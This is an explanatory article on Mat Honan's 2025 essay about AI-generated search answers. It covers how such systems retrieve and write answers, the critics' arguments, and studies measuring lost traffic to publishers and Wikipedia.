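# Mat Honan's essay "AI means the end of internet search as we've known it"

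## What the essay argues and how generative search works

"AI means the end of internet search as we've known it" is an essay by the American technology journalist Mat Honan, published in MIT Technology Review on 6 January 2025. It is about generative search, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) writes an answer from material retrieved from the web. Since the 1990s, search engines had mostly returned lists of links. Honan thinks written answers are the future of search and, on the whole, a better way to find things out. He also thinks they could deprive publishers of the readers who keep them in business and leave people with fewer facts in common.

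Honan has covered the technology industry for more than 20 years. His biography at MIT Technology Review lists earlier jobs as a columnist and senior writer at Wired and then as an executive editor at BuzzFeed News, where he launched the technology desk. He then became editor in chief of MIT Technology Review, and still held that post in October 2026, according to *MIT Technology Review Introduces New Print Editor, Previews "Impossible Ideas" Issue* (2026).

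The essay also ran in the print issue on breakthroughs, in a year when the magazine put generative AI search on its annual list of 10 Breakthrough Technologies. *Generative AI and other innovations topping MIT Technology Review's 2025 list* (McCoy, Barber and Ramirez, 2025) describes the list as the editors' attempt to predict which emerging technologies will matter most that year, and notes that their record is mixed. They picked software assistants like Siri early, but also picked "social TV", a way of watching a show remotely with friends. Honan's essay therefore supported a prediction his own magazine had just made.

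### From a query to a written answer

Generative search keeps most of the machinery of conventional search. A conventional search engine uses crawlers, programs that fetch web pages and follow their links, to build an index that lists the pages where each word occurs, much like the index at the back of a book. When someone types a query, the engine finds matching pages, ranks them and shows the links. Generative search also finds and ranks pages, but it then passes the text of the best matches to a language model, which writes a response. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and The Keyword's *Google AI search optimization guide* uses that term for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary results.

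Suppose someone asks whether an old painted crib is safe for a baby. The system may first split the question into several parallel queries, such as one about lead paint in old furniture and another about current safety rules for cribs. Google calls this step "query fan-out", and Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, explained it on a podcast that Search Engine Journal reported on. The system then retrieves results for each query, and the model combines them into a single answer.

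According to The Keyword, fan-out's sub-queries run through the same ranking signals as any other Google search, so fan-out is probably less independent than Search Engine Journal suggests by calling it an entirely separate retrieval layer on top of ordinary ranking. A page that Google has never indexed therefore has little chance of being used in an answer. But a page that ranks poorly for the words the person typed may rank well for a sub-query, so the answer's sources may not match the links that the same question would once have produced.

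Next comes the writing. The retrieved passages go into the model's input together with the question, and the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the question $q$, the passages $d$ and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of those steps:

$$P(y \mid q, d) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid q, d, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

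The system retrieves the passages to make some continuations much more likely than others. But nothing in the formula forces the model to reproduce the passages faithfully, so it can still hallucinate, meaning it presents a false statement as fact, even when the retrieved sources are good.

The same question can also bring a different answer tomorrow, because language models commonly pick each token at random according to the probabilities in the formula. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the wording could reasonably differ, and the most likely word has a 90% chance at each. A run will pick the most likely word at all 20 only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). Most of these variations only change the phrasing, but a few may change the meaning. An operator can reduce the variation by always taking the most likely token or by storing an answer and reusing it, but the search index keeps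 changing too.

Last, the system places links near the text. How much they matter depends on what one thinks the answer is for. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, presents an AI Overview as a way to get the gist of a complicated topic and a starting point for exploring links. Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* describes the goal as immediate, comprehensive responses that reduce the need to click through several results. One feature can serve both purposes, but the sites that supplied the material have good reason to care how often people click through. Publishers fear that generative search will produce many more zero-click searches, which end without a click through to any website.

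Google's results page had given direct answers for years before 2025, and Honan explains what was new about AI Overviews. Featured snippets, shown at the top of the results, quote a passage word for word from one web page. Other panels show facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database about people, places and things. Both can be wrong, but anyone who doubts an answer can look up the web page or database entry it came from, and somebody can correct it there. An AI Overview may be entirely new each time, composed on the spot from a model's predictions and an index of the web.

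The contrast is slightly overstated, since an AI Overview includes links that a careful reader can follow. But the sentence she wants to check may not appear on any of the linked pages. Correcting a source page would not reliably fix the answer either, because the next version may draw on other pages. The lack of a fixed text, more than any lack of sources, separates the new feature from the old ones.

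### The essay in order

Honan opens by claiming that the way search engines deliver information is undergoing its biggest change since the 1990s. He says people will ask questions in ordinary language instead of typing keywords, and will get answers instead of links.

Honan's account was premature as a description of January 2025. Nick Eubanks of Semrush, a digital marketing platform, told Communications of the ACM that AI Overviews appeared on only 6% of Google queries that month. By May the figure was nearly 20%, so Honan was right about the direction and speed of the change. Links did not disappear, however. In *The Future of Search*, an essay that the London Review of Books published in edited form that November, MacKenzie (2025) still described a Google search as bringing up relevant links almost at once, and listed the AI Overview among the clutter that users may have to scroll past.

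Honan then recounts the history of search, starting with Archie, which students at McGill University in Montreal built in 1990. Archie searched the names of files on remote servers but not their contents. After the web arrived, Yahoo offered a directory of sites sorted by category, and later engines such as AltaVista indexed the text of the pages themselves. Site owners soon learned to stuff their pages with keywords to rise in the results. Google, launched in 1998, did better by also counting links, so a page ranked higher if many other pages linked to it, especially if those pages had many incoming links of their own.

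This history is part of the essay's argument. Each stage brought people closer to what they wanted, from a file name to a page to a well-chosen page, and a written answer looks like the next stage. Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search, made a version of this argument to Honan by listing the many kinds of direct answer that Google already gave. But the history also includes the keyword-stuffers, who existed because search engines had become the web's main source of referral traffic, the visits that reach a site through links on other sites. Publishers let the engines copy their pages and got visitors in return. Written answers put that exchange in doubt, which no earlier stage in Honan's history did.

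He then compares three products. Google began testing its AI-written answers in May 2023 and released them to users in the United States a year later. PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on why search won't die when AI answers everything* disputes some observers' view that this was a hurried reply to ChatGPT. Drawing on an interview with Reid, who runs Google Search, it reports that AI Overviews became possible once models were efficient enough to answer quickly and good enough to leave people better off. This explanation is plausible, although it is also the one a company in Google's position would prefer.

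The second product comes from Perplexity, a startup that built its whole service around written answers with citations. Honan's most alarming anecdote is about a Perplexity article that closely followed a paywalled Forbes story.

The third is ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced the search feature for paying users on 31 October 2024, and the company opened it to all logged-in users on 16 December, three weeks before Honan's essay came out. OpenAI built the feature on a version of its GPT-4o model with further training for search. It did not need its own full web index because it could use outside search providers and material that partner publishers supplied directly. A search runs when the model's output calls for one or when the user clicks a web search icon, and a button under the response opens a sidebar of sources. In an example from the launch post, a user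 asks about the weather in Positano, on the Italian coast, and then for somewhere to have dinner there on Friday night. ChatGPT can use the earlier part of the chat to answer a follow-up, whereas the standard search box treated each query more or less separately.

Google's part of this comparison has dated the fastest, because in the 16 months after the essay the company moved toward the kind of search Honan described. In May 2025 it launched AI Mode in the United States, a conversational search feature that takes long questions and follow-ups. Solis's *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique* quotes Google as saying that the feature works by "issuing a multitude of queries simultaneously on your behalf". PPC Land reports that since January 2026 people have been able to move straight from an AI Overview into an AI Mode conversation. In May 2026 Google announced what it called the biggest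 change to its search bar in 25 years. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul* reports that AI Mode still did not become the default, though many in publishing expected that it eventually would.

After describing the products, Honan turns to their hazards. Language models produce false statements in a confident tone. Publishers may lose the traffic they depend on. And if a system writes a new answer for each person, there may no longer be a canonical answer, Honan's term for one stable answer that everyone who asks the same question would find. He does not treat any of these hazards as a reason to stop. The essay closes by presenting search as a step toward AI agents, which carry out tasks for people instead of only telling them how.

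### Whom Honan asked, and what he stood to lose

At Google, Honan interviewed Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, along with Reid and Nayak. At OpenAI he spoke to Nicholas Turley, who led the ChatGPT product, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, and Varun Shetty, who handled media partnerships. The seventh interviewee was Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience research company, who has long studied how many searches end without a click.

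Six of the seven people on that list worked for companies that were selling generative search, and OpenAI's launch post credits all three of its people by name for their part in ChatGPT search. The six were well placed to explain what the products were for and how they worked, but not to say whether the products would hurt anyone. On that question, the essay relies on Fishkin and on Honan's own experience as an editor.

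Honan acknowledges that he edits a publication that needs readers to visit it, and discloses that the magazine had been in talks about licensing deals, in which an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. These interests conflict, because fewer visits would hurt MIT Technology Review, while a licence would give it income from the business that was taking those visits away.

Other publishers had already chosen to work with OpenAI by then. OpenAI's post lists more than a dozen news partners, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times and Condé Nast, and quotes Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, who expects AI search to become a primary way of getting information. A partner's praise in a launch announcement is weak evidence about the product, but it does show that publishers did not all share the same grievance. Honan's mix of enthusiasm and alarm was fairly natural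 for someone in his job.

Honan returned to the subject in February 2025, in a roundtable discussion with his colleague Niall Firth that was also published by the magazine. He comments on the week's headlines every Friday in *The real story behind the biggest news in tech*, a newsletter for subscribers only.

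## Whether answers should replace links: Honan's case and his critics

Honan argues that written answers suit questions that keyword search has always handled badly. Keywords work best for people who already know the name of what they're looking for, but someone who sees an unfamiliar bird in the yard may only be able to describe it. A refrigerator fault or a strange noise from the car poses the same problem. With generative search, a description is enough, and Honan calls searching this way "amazing" and "addictive".

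He also likes being able to ask about several things at once, such as when planning a trip to Tokyo. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a public radio broadcast from May 2026, includes a clip of Liz Reid giving the similar example of a day's hike with great views, dog-friendly trails and a lunch spot with convenient parking. Probably no single web page answers that, so a person working from links would have to find the trails, check which ones allow dogs and then look for restaurants nearby.

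Reid told Honan that organizing web pages, which Google had done for most of its history, is not the same as organizing information. She is right about questions like the hike, where the facts are spread across different pages and readers don't much care who wrote them. For other questions the whole page is useful, because its author, date and purpose help a reader decide whether to believe it.

Honan's remaining reason, that ordinary results had become "increasingly cluttered and daunting to navigate", is weaker. He concedes that people were using Google more than ever, and MacKenzie, whose queries are often obscure, still thought it quite likely that one of the links would take him to what he wanted. Much of the clutter is also advertising, which a company can put around an answer as easily as around a list of links.

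Even critics accept much of this case. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter who spent most of the On Point broadcast warning about Google's plans, said that a direct answer may often be better than hunting through a random web page. Honan goes further, saying that AI offers a better experience for "just about any kind of question".

### Knowing without learning

Honan then asks, "Who wants to have to learn when you can just know?" He introduces the question with "and maybe", so he may be partly teasing.

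Almost no driver who hears a noise in the car and wonders whether it is safe to drive home wants to study wheel bearings. But someone who wants to understand a subject may not remember an answer that came easily. Tina Grotzer, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, told On Point that learning takes effort, that people strengthen a memory each time they retrieve it, and that struggling with a problem builds durable understanding. Learners also need to see how their question connects to related ones.

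Grotzer's argument doesn't show that links are better for learning, because not all effort helps people learn. Someone studying birds learns a good deal from comparing three field guides that disagree, but hardly anything from guessing search keywords. Generative search spares people both tasks. Whether they lose anything depends on whether they wanted to understand something or only to get something done.

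### Belshaw's response

Few people seem to have answered Honan directly, and most other pages that carry the essay's title repost or summarize it. The exception is *Who wants to have to speak the language of search engines*, a blog post by Doug Belshaw, who writes about technology and digital literacy. Its title comes from a question in Honan's essay.

He does not defend Google's links. He gave up Google search about a decade before writing the post, and uses DuckDuckGo, a conventional search engine, alongside a paid Perplexity account. He calls Perplexity excellent, partly because it bypasses advertising, and tends to save it for questions that would otherwise take several searches. For example, he wanted a Chrome extension that would take screenshots of a page behind a login, stitch them together and make an animation scrolling from top to bottom. Nothing did exactly that, but Perplexity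 offered several ways to get close.

Belshaw agrees with Honan that search in ordinary language, with sources shown, is the future, but he complains about what the essay leaves out. He finds it weird that Honan mentions Perplexity but focuses mainly on Google and OpenAI, and never tells readers that Perplexity lets them choose which model writes their answers. Belshaw had picked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's lighter models. He also objects that Honan raises copyright and hallucination rather than sustainability and privacy. He doesn't address Honan's worry about the loss of canonical answers.

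Belshaw writes that even a light model uses a lot more energy, and more water for cooling data centres, than a single DuckDuckGo search. He gives no figures, and a single search is the wrong comparison for someone who uses Perplexity for questions that would otherwise take several searches. It is still fair to point out that Honan leaves this out of an essay about replacing billions of ordinary searches.

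Belshaw's point about privacy remains relevant. A system can tailor its answers to someone it knows a lot about, but that person has to trust the company holding the information. Belshaw was increasingly wary of trusting companies like OpenAI, though he had cancelled his ChatGPT subscription and then resubscribed the week before. In May 2026, Google extended its option to connect Gmail and Google Photos with AI Mode to nearly 200 countries and territories, according to its *A new era for AI Search*.

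Belshaw's last worry, which is close to Honan's question about learning, is that people have less incentive to form their own interpretation when a system presents "the answer". He thinks Honan only hints at this risk. But he calls the internet "a giant justification machine already" and seems to doubt that answers will make it worse, though his sentence appears to be missing a "not". He expects that people may just get a bit lazier. He was also pleased that Perplexity had drawn on a colleague's post for an answer about technology and power, which he took as another reason to work in the open.

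### The objection of principle

The most basic objection to AI search is older than Honan's essay. In 2021, Don Metzler and other Google researchers proposed that search could become a conversation with a language model, which would answer much as a human expert might. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington argued against this idea in their 2022 paper "Situating Search", and Honan's magazine covered the dispute that March.

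Bender told MIT Technology Review that it is "infantilizing" to suppose people get information by having an expert hand it to them. Shah complained that people who receive a single answer cannot see where it came from or whether the sources disagree. Benno Stein of Bauhaus University in Weimar had published a paper on direct answers with two colleagues in 2020. He thought that a single recommended answer took search technology a step too far, and his co-author Matthias Hagen said that the answer to most questions is "It depends".

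Shah and Bender gave the example of a search for the ugliest language in India. Google had responded with a snippet naming Kannada, which around 40 million people speak. A more accurate source would not have helped, because the question itself was the problem. Shah wanted search tools to be able to respond, "That's a dumb question."

The 2022 article calls language models "mindless mimics" that cannot reason, which is hard to defend about the models of 2026. But Bender and Stein both said their objection did not depend on the technology's limits, so better models don't refute it. Stein thought that even perfect technology would not give perfect answers.

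Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, also objects that when he searches he wants documents rather than answers, because he wants to understand what different people say about the same thing. He quotes Tony Hirst, who points out that skimming a set of resources and realizing they don't contain the answer "tells you something". For example, someone who reads ten pages about a food supplement and finds no mention of a clinical trial has learned that the evidence may be thin. An AI-generated answer could include the same information, but the reader would have to take it on trust.

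In another post, about an essay by Alan Levine, Downes distinguishes research to solve problems from research to discover things, and says that people in business care mostly about solving problems. Honan's examples are nearly all problems to solve. He grants that people will always want to discover new sources, but says that links are "taking a back seat". He and Downes could each be right about their own searches, in which case they disagree mainly about what a search engine should do by default.

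### The reply that the sources are still there

Defenders of generative search reply that it still shows its sources. Google has told Germain this many times. In *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Mode and AI Overviews.

Meghna Chakrabarti, the host of On Point, tried AI Mode on the air by asking whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy. It listed arguments on both sides, much as Stein had suggested in 2022. But she found the arguments very basic, and the only link next to the argument that the rulings hurt democracy led to an Instagram page. A longer list at the side of the screen included The Washington Post and the National Constitution Center, but a reader would have had to work out which source supported which claim.

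ChatGPT users seldom follow links to outside websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed such links in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, against 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough, because a session can include several questions, many of which need no web search. People followed links more often when their work called for it, in 12.9% of sessions surrounded by visits to academic research sites. Links partly meet Shah's demand that systems make clear where information comes from, but they do less for Downes, who wants to read the documents themselves.

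### An experiment with chat and filters

Researchers can test whether people do better by chatting. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. They randomly gave each person one of three interfaces: menus with a keyword box, a chat window, or both. To measure how much participants valued the event they chose, the researchers asked them to choose between the ticket and various amounts of cash up to $50. One participant in 20 received what they had picked, which gave everyone a reason to choose honestly.

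| Interface | Average value of chosen event | Average search time | Satisfaction with event (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and keywords | $27.93 | 2.75 minutes | 5.88 |
| Chat only | $24.97 | 3.57 minutes | 5.32 |
| Both | $30.44 | 2.91 minutes | 6.04 |

People who had only chat took longer and were less satisfied than those who had only menus or both tools. They also valued their events less than people with both tools did, though the difference in value between chat and menus could be due to chance. Chat users did worse mainly when they were exploring with nothing specific in mind, and those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well as the other groups.

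Allu and Kagan offer two explanations. People with an empty chat box guessed what the catalogue held, so they searched too narrowly or asked for events it didn't have. They also put their effort into writing requests and then often took one of the first suggestions.

This complicates Honan's claim that people no longer have to articulate precisely what they are looking for. Someone can describe a bird because they have seen it in the yard, but someone who wants a fun Friday night may have nothing to describe until they have seen what is on.

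The experiment covered leisure choices from a closed catalogue, so it provides little evidence about the broken refrigerator. Newer models didn't improve the results, but every model received the same retrieved events and only worded the reply, so a smarter model had no chance to find better ones. The experiment does support offering chat alongside older tools, since people with both did about as well as people with menus alone.

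### Google changed the box and kept the links

Google's redesign of its search box in May 2026 brought search much closer to the conversational questions that Honan had predicted. Michigan Public (2026) described the old box as an austere, single-line field. The new one expands as people type, helps them phrase the question, and accepts images, files, videos and browser tabs. But Google promised that people would continue to get "a range of results", and according to Digiday it has a commercial reason to keep links, because search advertising is its main source of revenue.

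Google has since pushed people toward AI answers while keeping ordinary search available. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported in August that some AI Overviews on desktop computers were opening fully expanded, with a box that leads to AI Mode. In November, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, Google turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a switch between AI Mode and ordinary search.

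Links have even returned inside AI Mode. In December, Schwartz's *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* (2026) described a card there that looks like the first result of an ordinary search and sometimes appears without an AI response. This makes sense for people who want to reach a particular site, since a paragraph about a bank is no use to someone who typed its name to find its website.

More than 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews, according to Google figures reported in Digiday, and over a billion use AI Mode. The AI Overviews figure is weak evidence that people prefer answers to links. Germain pointed out that people use them because Google puts them at the top of the most popular information tool in the world. The AI Mode figure is stronger evidence because people generally have to enter that feature, although Google steers them there.

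### How people combine chat and search

Rand Fishkin told Honan that chatbots were not yet cannibalizing web search. In the panel that Shi and colleagues studied, the share of households using Google each month stayed near 49% while ChatGPT's share rose from 4.6% to a peak of almost 8%. Hardly anyone was abandoning Google, but households could have kept using it while searching less.

Shi and colleagues followed 1,008 households that took up ChatGPT and compared them with households that adopted it later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about the first four weeks, then fell, and by weeks 20 to 30 were down by about 39% of their earlier average. ChatGPT may not have caused all of this. A person might start using it during a job hunt, for example, and then search less because the hunt is over.

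The researchers therefore also studied a change that households had not chosen. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Compared with users of Google's Gemini chatbot, the newly eligible households showed no detectable overall change in conventional searching. But those that had searched less beforehand cut their weekly searches by 3.71, or about 36%. This is decent evidence that, at least for these households, a chatbot with web search replaced some conventional searches.

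Other studies differ on the overall effect. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites one that found searches fell by roughly 20% after people adopted chatbots, and another, by Gholami and colleagues, that found people visited a larger number of distinct websites.

People also use the two tools together. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) examined the browsing of a panel in the United States and Britain in February 2026. They treated any stretch of activity without a 30-minute break as one session. Averaged across users, 46% of sessions that included a chatbot also included a conventional search. The search came before the first chatbot message in about 34% of chatbot sessions and after the last in about 24%, so people searched before chatting more often than after. In another 34% of chatbot sessions, people visited no other web page.

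Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in AI search, and they don't disclose the size of the panel. The share of chatbot sessions with no other browsing also ranged from 51% in the United States to 21% in Britain. Iannelli and Ai found the same overall pattern in March, but they avoid concluding anything about whether chatbots reduce searching.

By November 2026 OpenAI was claiming that ChatGPT handled about one search-like query for every five on Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company had not explained how it compared the figures. Shi and colleagues add that OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, which at least excludes tasks such as writing poems. The European Commission had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine that August. Google had reported record queries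 in May, so none of this means that it was shrinking. Fishkin was probably right about early 2025, but his "not yet" no longer holds for every household.

### Agents and advertising

Honan expected search to lead to agents that would book and buy things for people. In May 2026, Google announced plans that would do part of this. Its agents would watch the web for new apartment listings or sneaker releases and send alerts. For bookings, such as a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night, Search would gather prices and availability, but users would follow a link to finish booking with the provider. Google also said that people in the United States could have it call businesses for them in some categories, including home repair and pet care.

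Allu and Kagan cite a 2026 survey in which 58% of US consumers were open to AI-assisted shopping but only 6% had tried it. Honan's forecast about agents looks right about the direction of change, but early.

The advertising forecast came true in 13 months. Honan wrote that OpenAI carried no advertising, "at least not yet", and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* dates the launch of ChatGPT's ads to February 2026. By the end of August, they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

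In October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that ChatGPT ads had more than 100,000 advertisers and reached 89 countries. The Information gives 83 countries, but adding the 26 new ones to its September figure of 63 makes 89. OpenAI argues that advertising helps pay for a free version of ChatGPT, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription. But advertising also weakens Honan's case that answers are an escape from clutter, because OpenAI now has the same reason as Google to fill the page with ads.

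## Whether AI answers take readers away from publishers

In June 2024 Forbes published a paywalled exclusive about a secretive military drone project backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Perplexity soon published its own free article that closely followed the Forbes story. Honan writes that this gave him a vision of the future. Perplexity did credit Forbes, but readers who already knew the substance of the exclusive had little reason to follow the link, let alone subscribe.

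The episode is an extreme case because Perplexity's article relied heavily on one outlet's reporting. An ordinary AI Overview draws on several pages, each of which might lose only a few visits, so the effect on publishers depends on how those losses add up. Rand Fishkin told Honan that sites dependent on Google were in trouble. Sundar Pichai said people use search as a jumping-off point, and Liz Reid said niche sites benefit.

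Nilay Patel, editor in chief of The Verge, had already named the worst case "Google Zero", which Columbia Journalism Review describes as the point when search traffic from Google vanishes for some publishers. When Google released AI Overviews in May 2024, the head of the News Media Alliance, a publishers' lobby group, called the change "catastrophic".

Reid has since written, in August 2025, that total clicks to websites were fairly stable and that their quality had improved, but she gave no figures. Google also argues that the visits it no longer sends are mostly "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and leaves almost at once. If so, most of the visits publishers are losing were worth very little.

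### What happened to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses Google's uneven release of AI Overviews to study their effect on visits to Wikipedia. Americans got AI Overviews by default in May 2024, but the European Union didn't get them until at least early 2025. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024 for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and about 530,000 that exist in both English and French. If people had lost interest in a topic, visits should have fallen in both languages.

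They modelled the expected visits $R$ to article $i$ in language $l$ and month $m$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{i,l,m}] = \exp(\alpha_{i,l} + \delta_m + \beta \cdot \text{English}_l \cdot \text{Post}_m)$$

The term $\alpha$ accounts for each article's popularity in each language, and $\delta$ for anything that affected both languages that month. The coefficient $\beta$ measures any additional change in English from May 2024 onward. Compared with German, $\beta$ was −0.0561, a fall of 5.45% ($e^{-0.0561} \approx 0.9455$). Compared with French, the fall was 4.82%. Together, the two estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

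This is an average over everyone who reached English Wikipedia from a search engine, including people who never saw an overview. Only about 40% of the site's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews on only some searches, so the effect on people who did see one was probably larger.

The size of the fall is less certain than those decimals suggest. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.53%. The researchers also calculated that the result would still hold if English had drifted from the other languages for unrelated reasons by up to 40% of the largest change seen before May 2024 in the German comparison, or 35% in the French one. That is a modest margin. Google disputes the study's metric.

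### An experiment that hid the overviews

The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the study.

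Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people whose overviews were hidden clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.61 times per search. People who saw the overviews did so 0.38 times, a drop of about 38%. With overviews shown, 72% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% when they were hidden. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that would not have triggered an overview anyway, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

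A later revision of the paper reports a 39.8% fall in clicks, according to PPC Land. People in the two groups searched about equally often, so extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks. Clicks on sponsored links did not change measurably, which suggests that the overviews reduce visits to publishers without much effect on Google's advertising. Shi and colleagues cite a paper by Wang and colleagues on a second experiment, whose title also reports fewer referrals and no improvement for users.

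The experiment also tests the argument about bounce clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how quickly people left a site or how long they stayed. If overviews mainly removed hasty, worthless visits, the remaining visits should have been better on average. People whose overviews were hidden also rated their search experience about as highly as everyone else. This counts against Honan's view that written answers are a better experience, although two weeks of ordinary searching may include few of the hard questions he had in mind.

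Paid volunteers on desktop computers may not behave like everyone else, and the study didn't cover phones. The researchers also sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed in the study clicked through to publishers much less often than people using ordinary Google, but so many dropped out or found ways around the extension that the result is only suggestive.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), an observational study from Pew Research Center, found a similar pattern in the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview only 1% of the time. Overviews tend to appear for longer queries and questions, which may attract fewer clicks anyway, but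 the gap remained after the researchers accounted for these differences.

### Which sites gain

Reid's claim about niche sites has mixed support. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI search links to websites with few visitors less often than traditional search does. Findings on the visits that chatbots send look somewhat better for small sites. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that visits from chatbots were no more concentrated on a few websites than visits from search engines.

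In Shi and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's referrals were spread more widely than Google's. But ad-funded sites received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference, academic and software sites received a larger one. A good technical manual might benefit, but an ad-funded travel blog probably won't. ChatGPT also sent few visits to other sites. Over ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it to an outside site, compared with 9.6% for Google.

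Discussion sites can benefit from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* found that they increased activity on Reddit, apparently because a short summary of other people's experiences makes readers want to see the full discussion. AI Mode weakened the effect, since people can learn more by asking it follow-up questions. Google has been steering people toward AI Mode, so this benefit may not last.

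### Publishers' own figures

Many publishers report much larger losses than Wikipedia's. Ziff Davis, an American digital media company, lost 37% of its Google referrals, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). Its pages appeared in AI Overviews 2.7 billion times, ten times as often as people clicked through to them. Most of those appearances are not lost visits, because a page can appear in an overview without anyone noticing it.

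Digital Content Next, an American trade association, found a smaller median fall of 10% among 19 member companies in May and June 2025. Digiday reported that in Britain, the Professional Publishers Association told the competition regulator that many magazine brands had seen click-through rates fall by 10 to 25% in a year, even where their search rankings were stable. The stable rankings make it less likely that the brands had lost clicks by slipping down the results page. DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, told the regulator that click-through rates had fallen by up to 89%, a figure that describes the worst cases and not the loss to the whole business.

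These figures show what happened to the publishers but not why. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Two of those three years came before Google released AI Overviews. Publishers with steep declines also have more reason to publicize them, especially while asking regulators for help.

The timing of traffic declines can still provide a clue. In Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), Helen Havlak, publisher of The Verge, said that much of the decline in its Google traffic "lined up pretty clearly" with the rise of AI Overviews. Vox Media, which owned The Verge, began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

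UCLA Anderson Review also cites an analysis by Fishkin's company, SparkToro, which found that as many as 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to a public website in early 2026. AI Overviews can't be responsible for all of those, because in Agarwal and Sen's experiment more than half of the relevant searches ended without a click even when the overviews were hidden.

### How large and small figures can both be true

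Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up two measurements. One is how far clicks fall on a search that shows an overview. The other is how far a site's total search traffic falls, which also depends on how many of its visits come from such searches. If $s$ is that share and $r$ is the fall in clicks, the total loss is roughly

$$L = s \times r$$

Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a month from search. Futurism cites a study in which people were 58% less likely to click a link when an overview appeared. If overviews appear on 20% of the site's queries, it loses 11,600 visits ($100{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.58$). The publisher could truthfully report a 58% fall in clicks on those queries, while its total search traffic fell by 11.6%. The example assumes that each query used to bring in the same number of visits, that people search as often as before and that the site's rankings do not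 change.

In the newer figures from the randomized experiment, 42% of searches show an overview and clicks fall by 39.8% when one appears, so the loss is about 16.7%. The Wikipedia result is also consistent with this calculation. If only 40% of a site's visitors live where overviews exist, and a third of their searches show one, the same 39.8% fall in clicks reduces the site's search traffic by about 5%.

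The formula also suggests that overviews don't fully explain Ziff Davis's 37% loss. If an overview cuts clicks by 39.8%, overviews would have to appear on about 93% of the searches that used to bring the company visitors to cause a loss that large. That is possible if its subjects attract unusually many overviews, or if each overview cuts its clicks by more than the average. But the company may also have dropped in search rankings, or some of its readers may have switched to chatbots.

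Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns about $9 to $31 in advertising per thousand page views. If each lost visit means one lost page view, the site in the example loses about $100 to $360 a month. It also loses the chance to turn some of those visitors into subscribers, which could matter more to a newspaper.

### Blocking and opting out

Publishers' most common technical response has been to block AI companies' crawlers, using a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit a site. Zhao and Berman found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) that about 75% of top news publishers had done this, starting in mid-2023. In the six weeks after blocking, their weekly visits fell by about 7% compared with publishers that hadn't blocked crawlers by then.

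Some of that fall could be missing crawler visits, if the traffic services had counted crawlers as visitors. Zhao and Berman therefore checked a panel that records only people's browsing and found a fall of similar size, though the estimate was less certain. They suspect that readers became less familiar with publishers once chatbots stopped mentioning them. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

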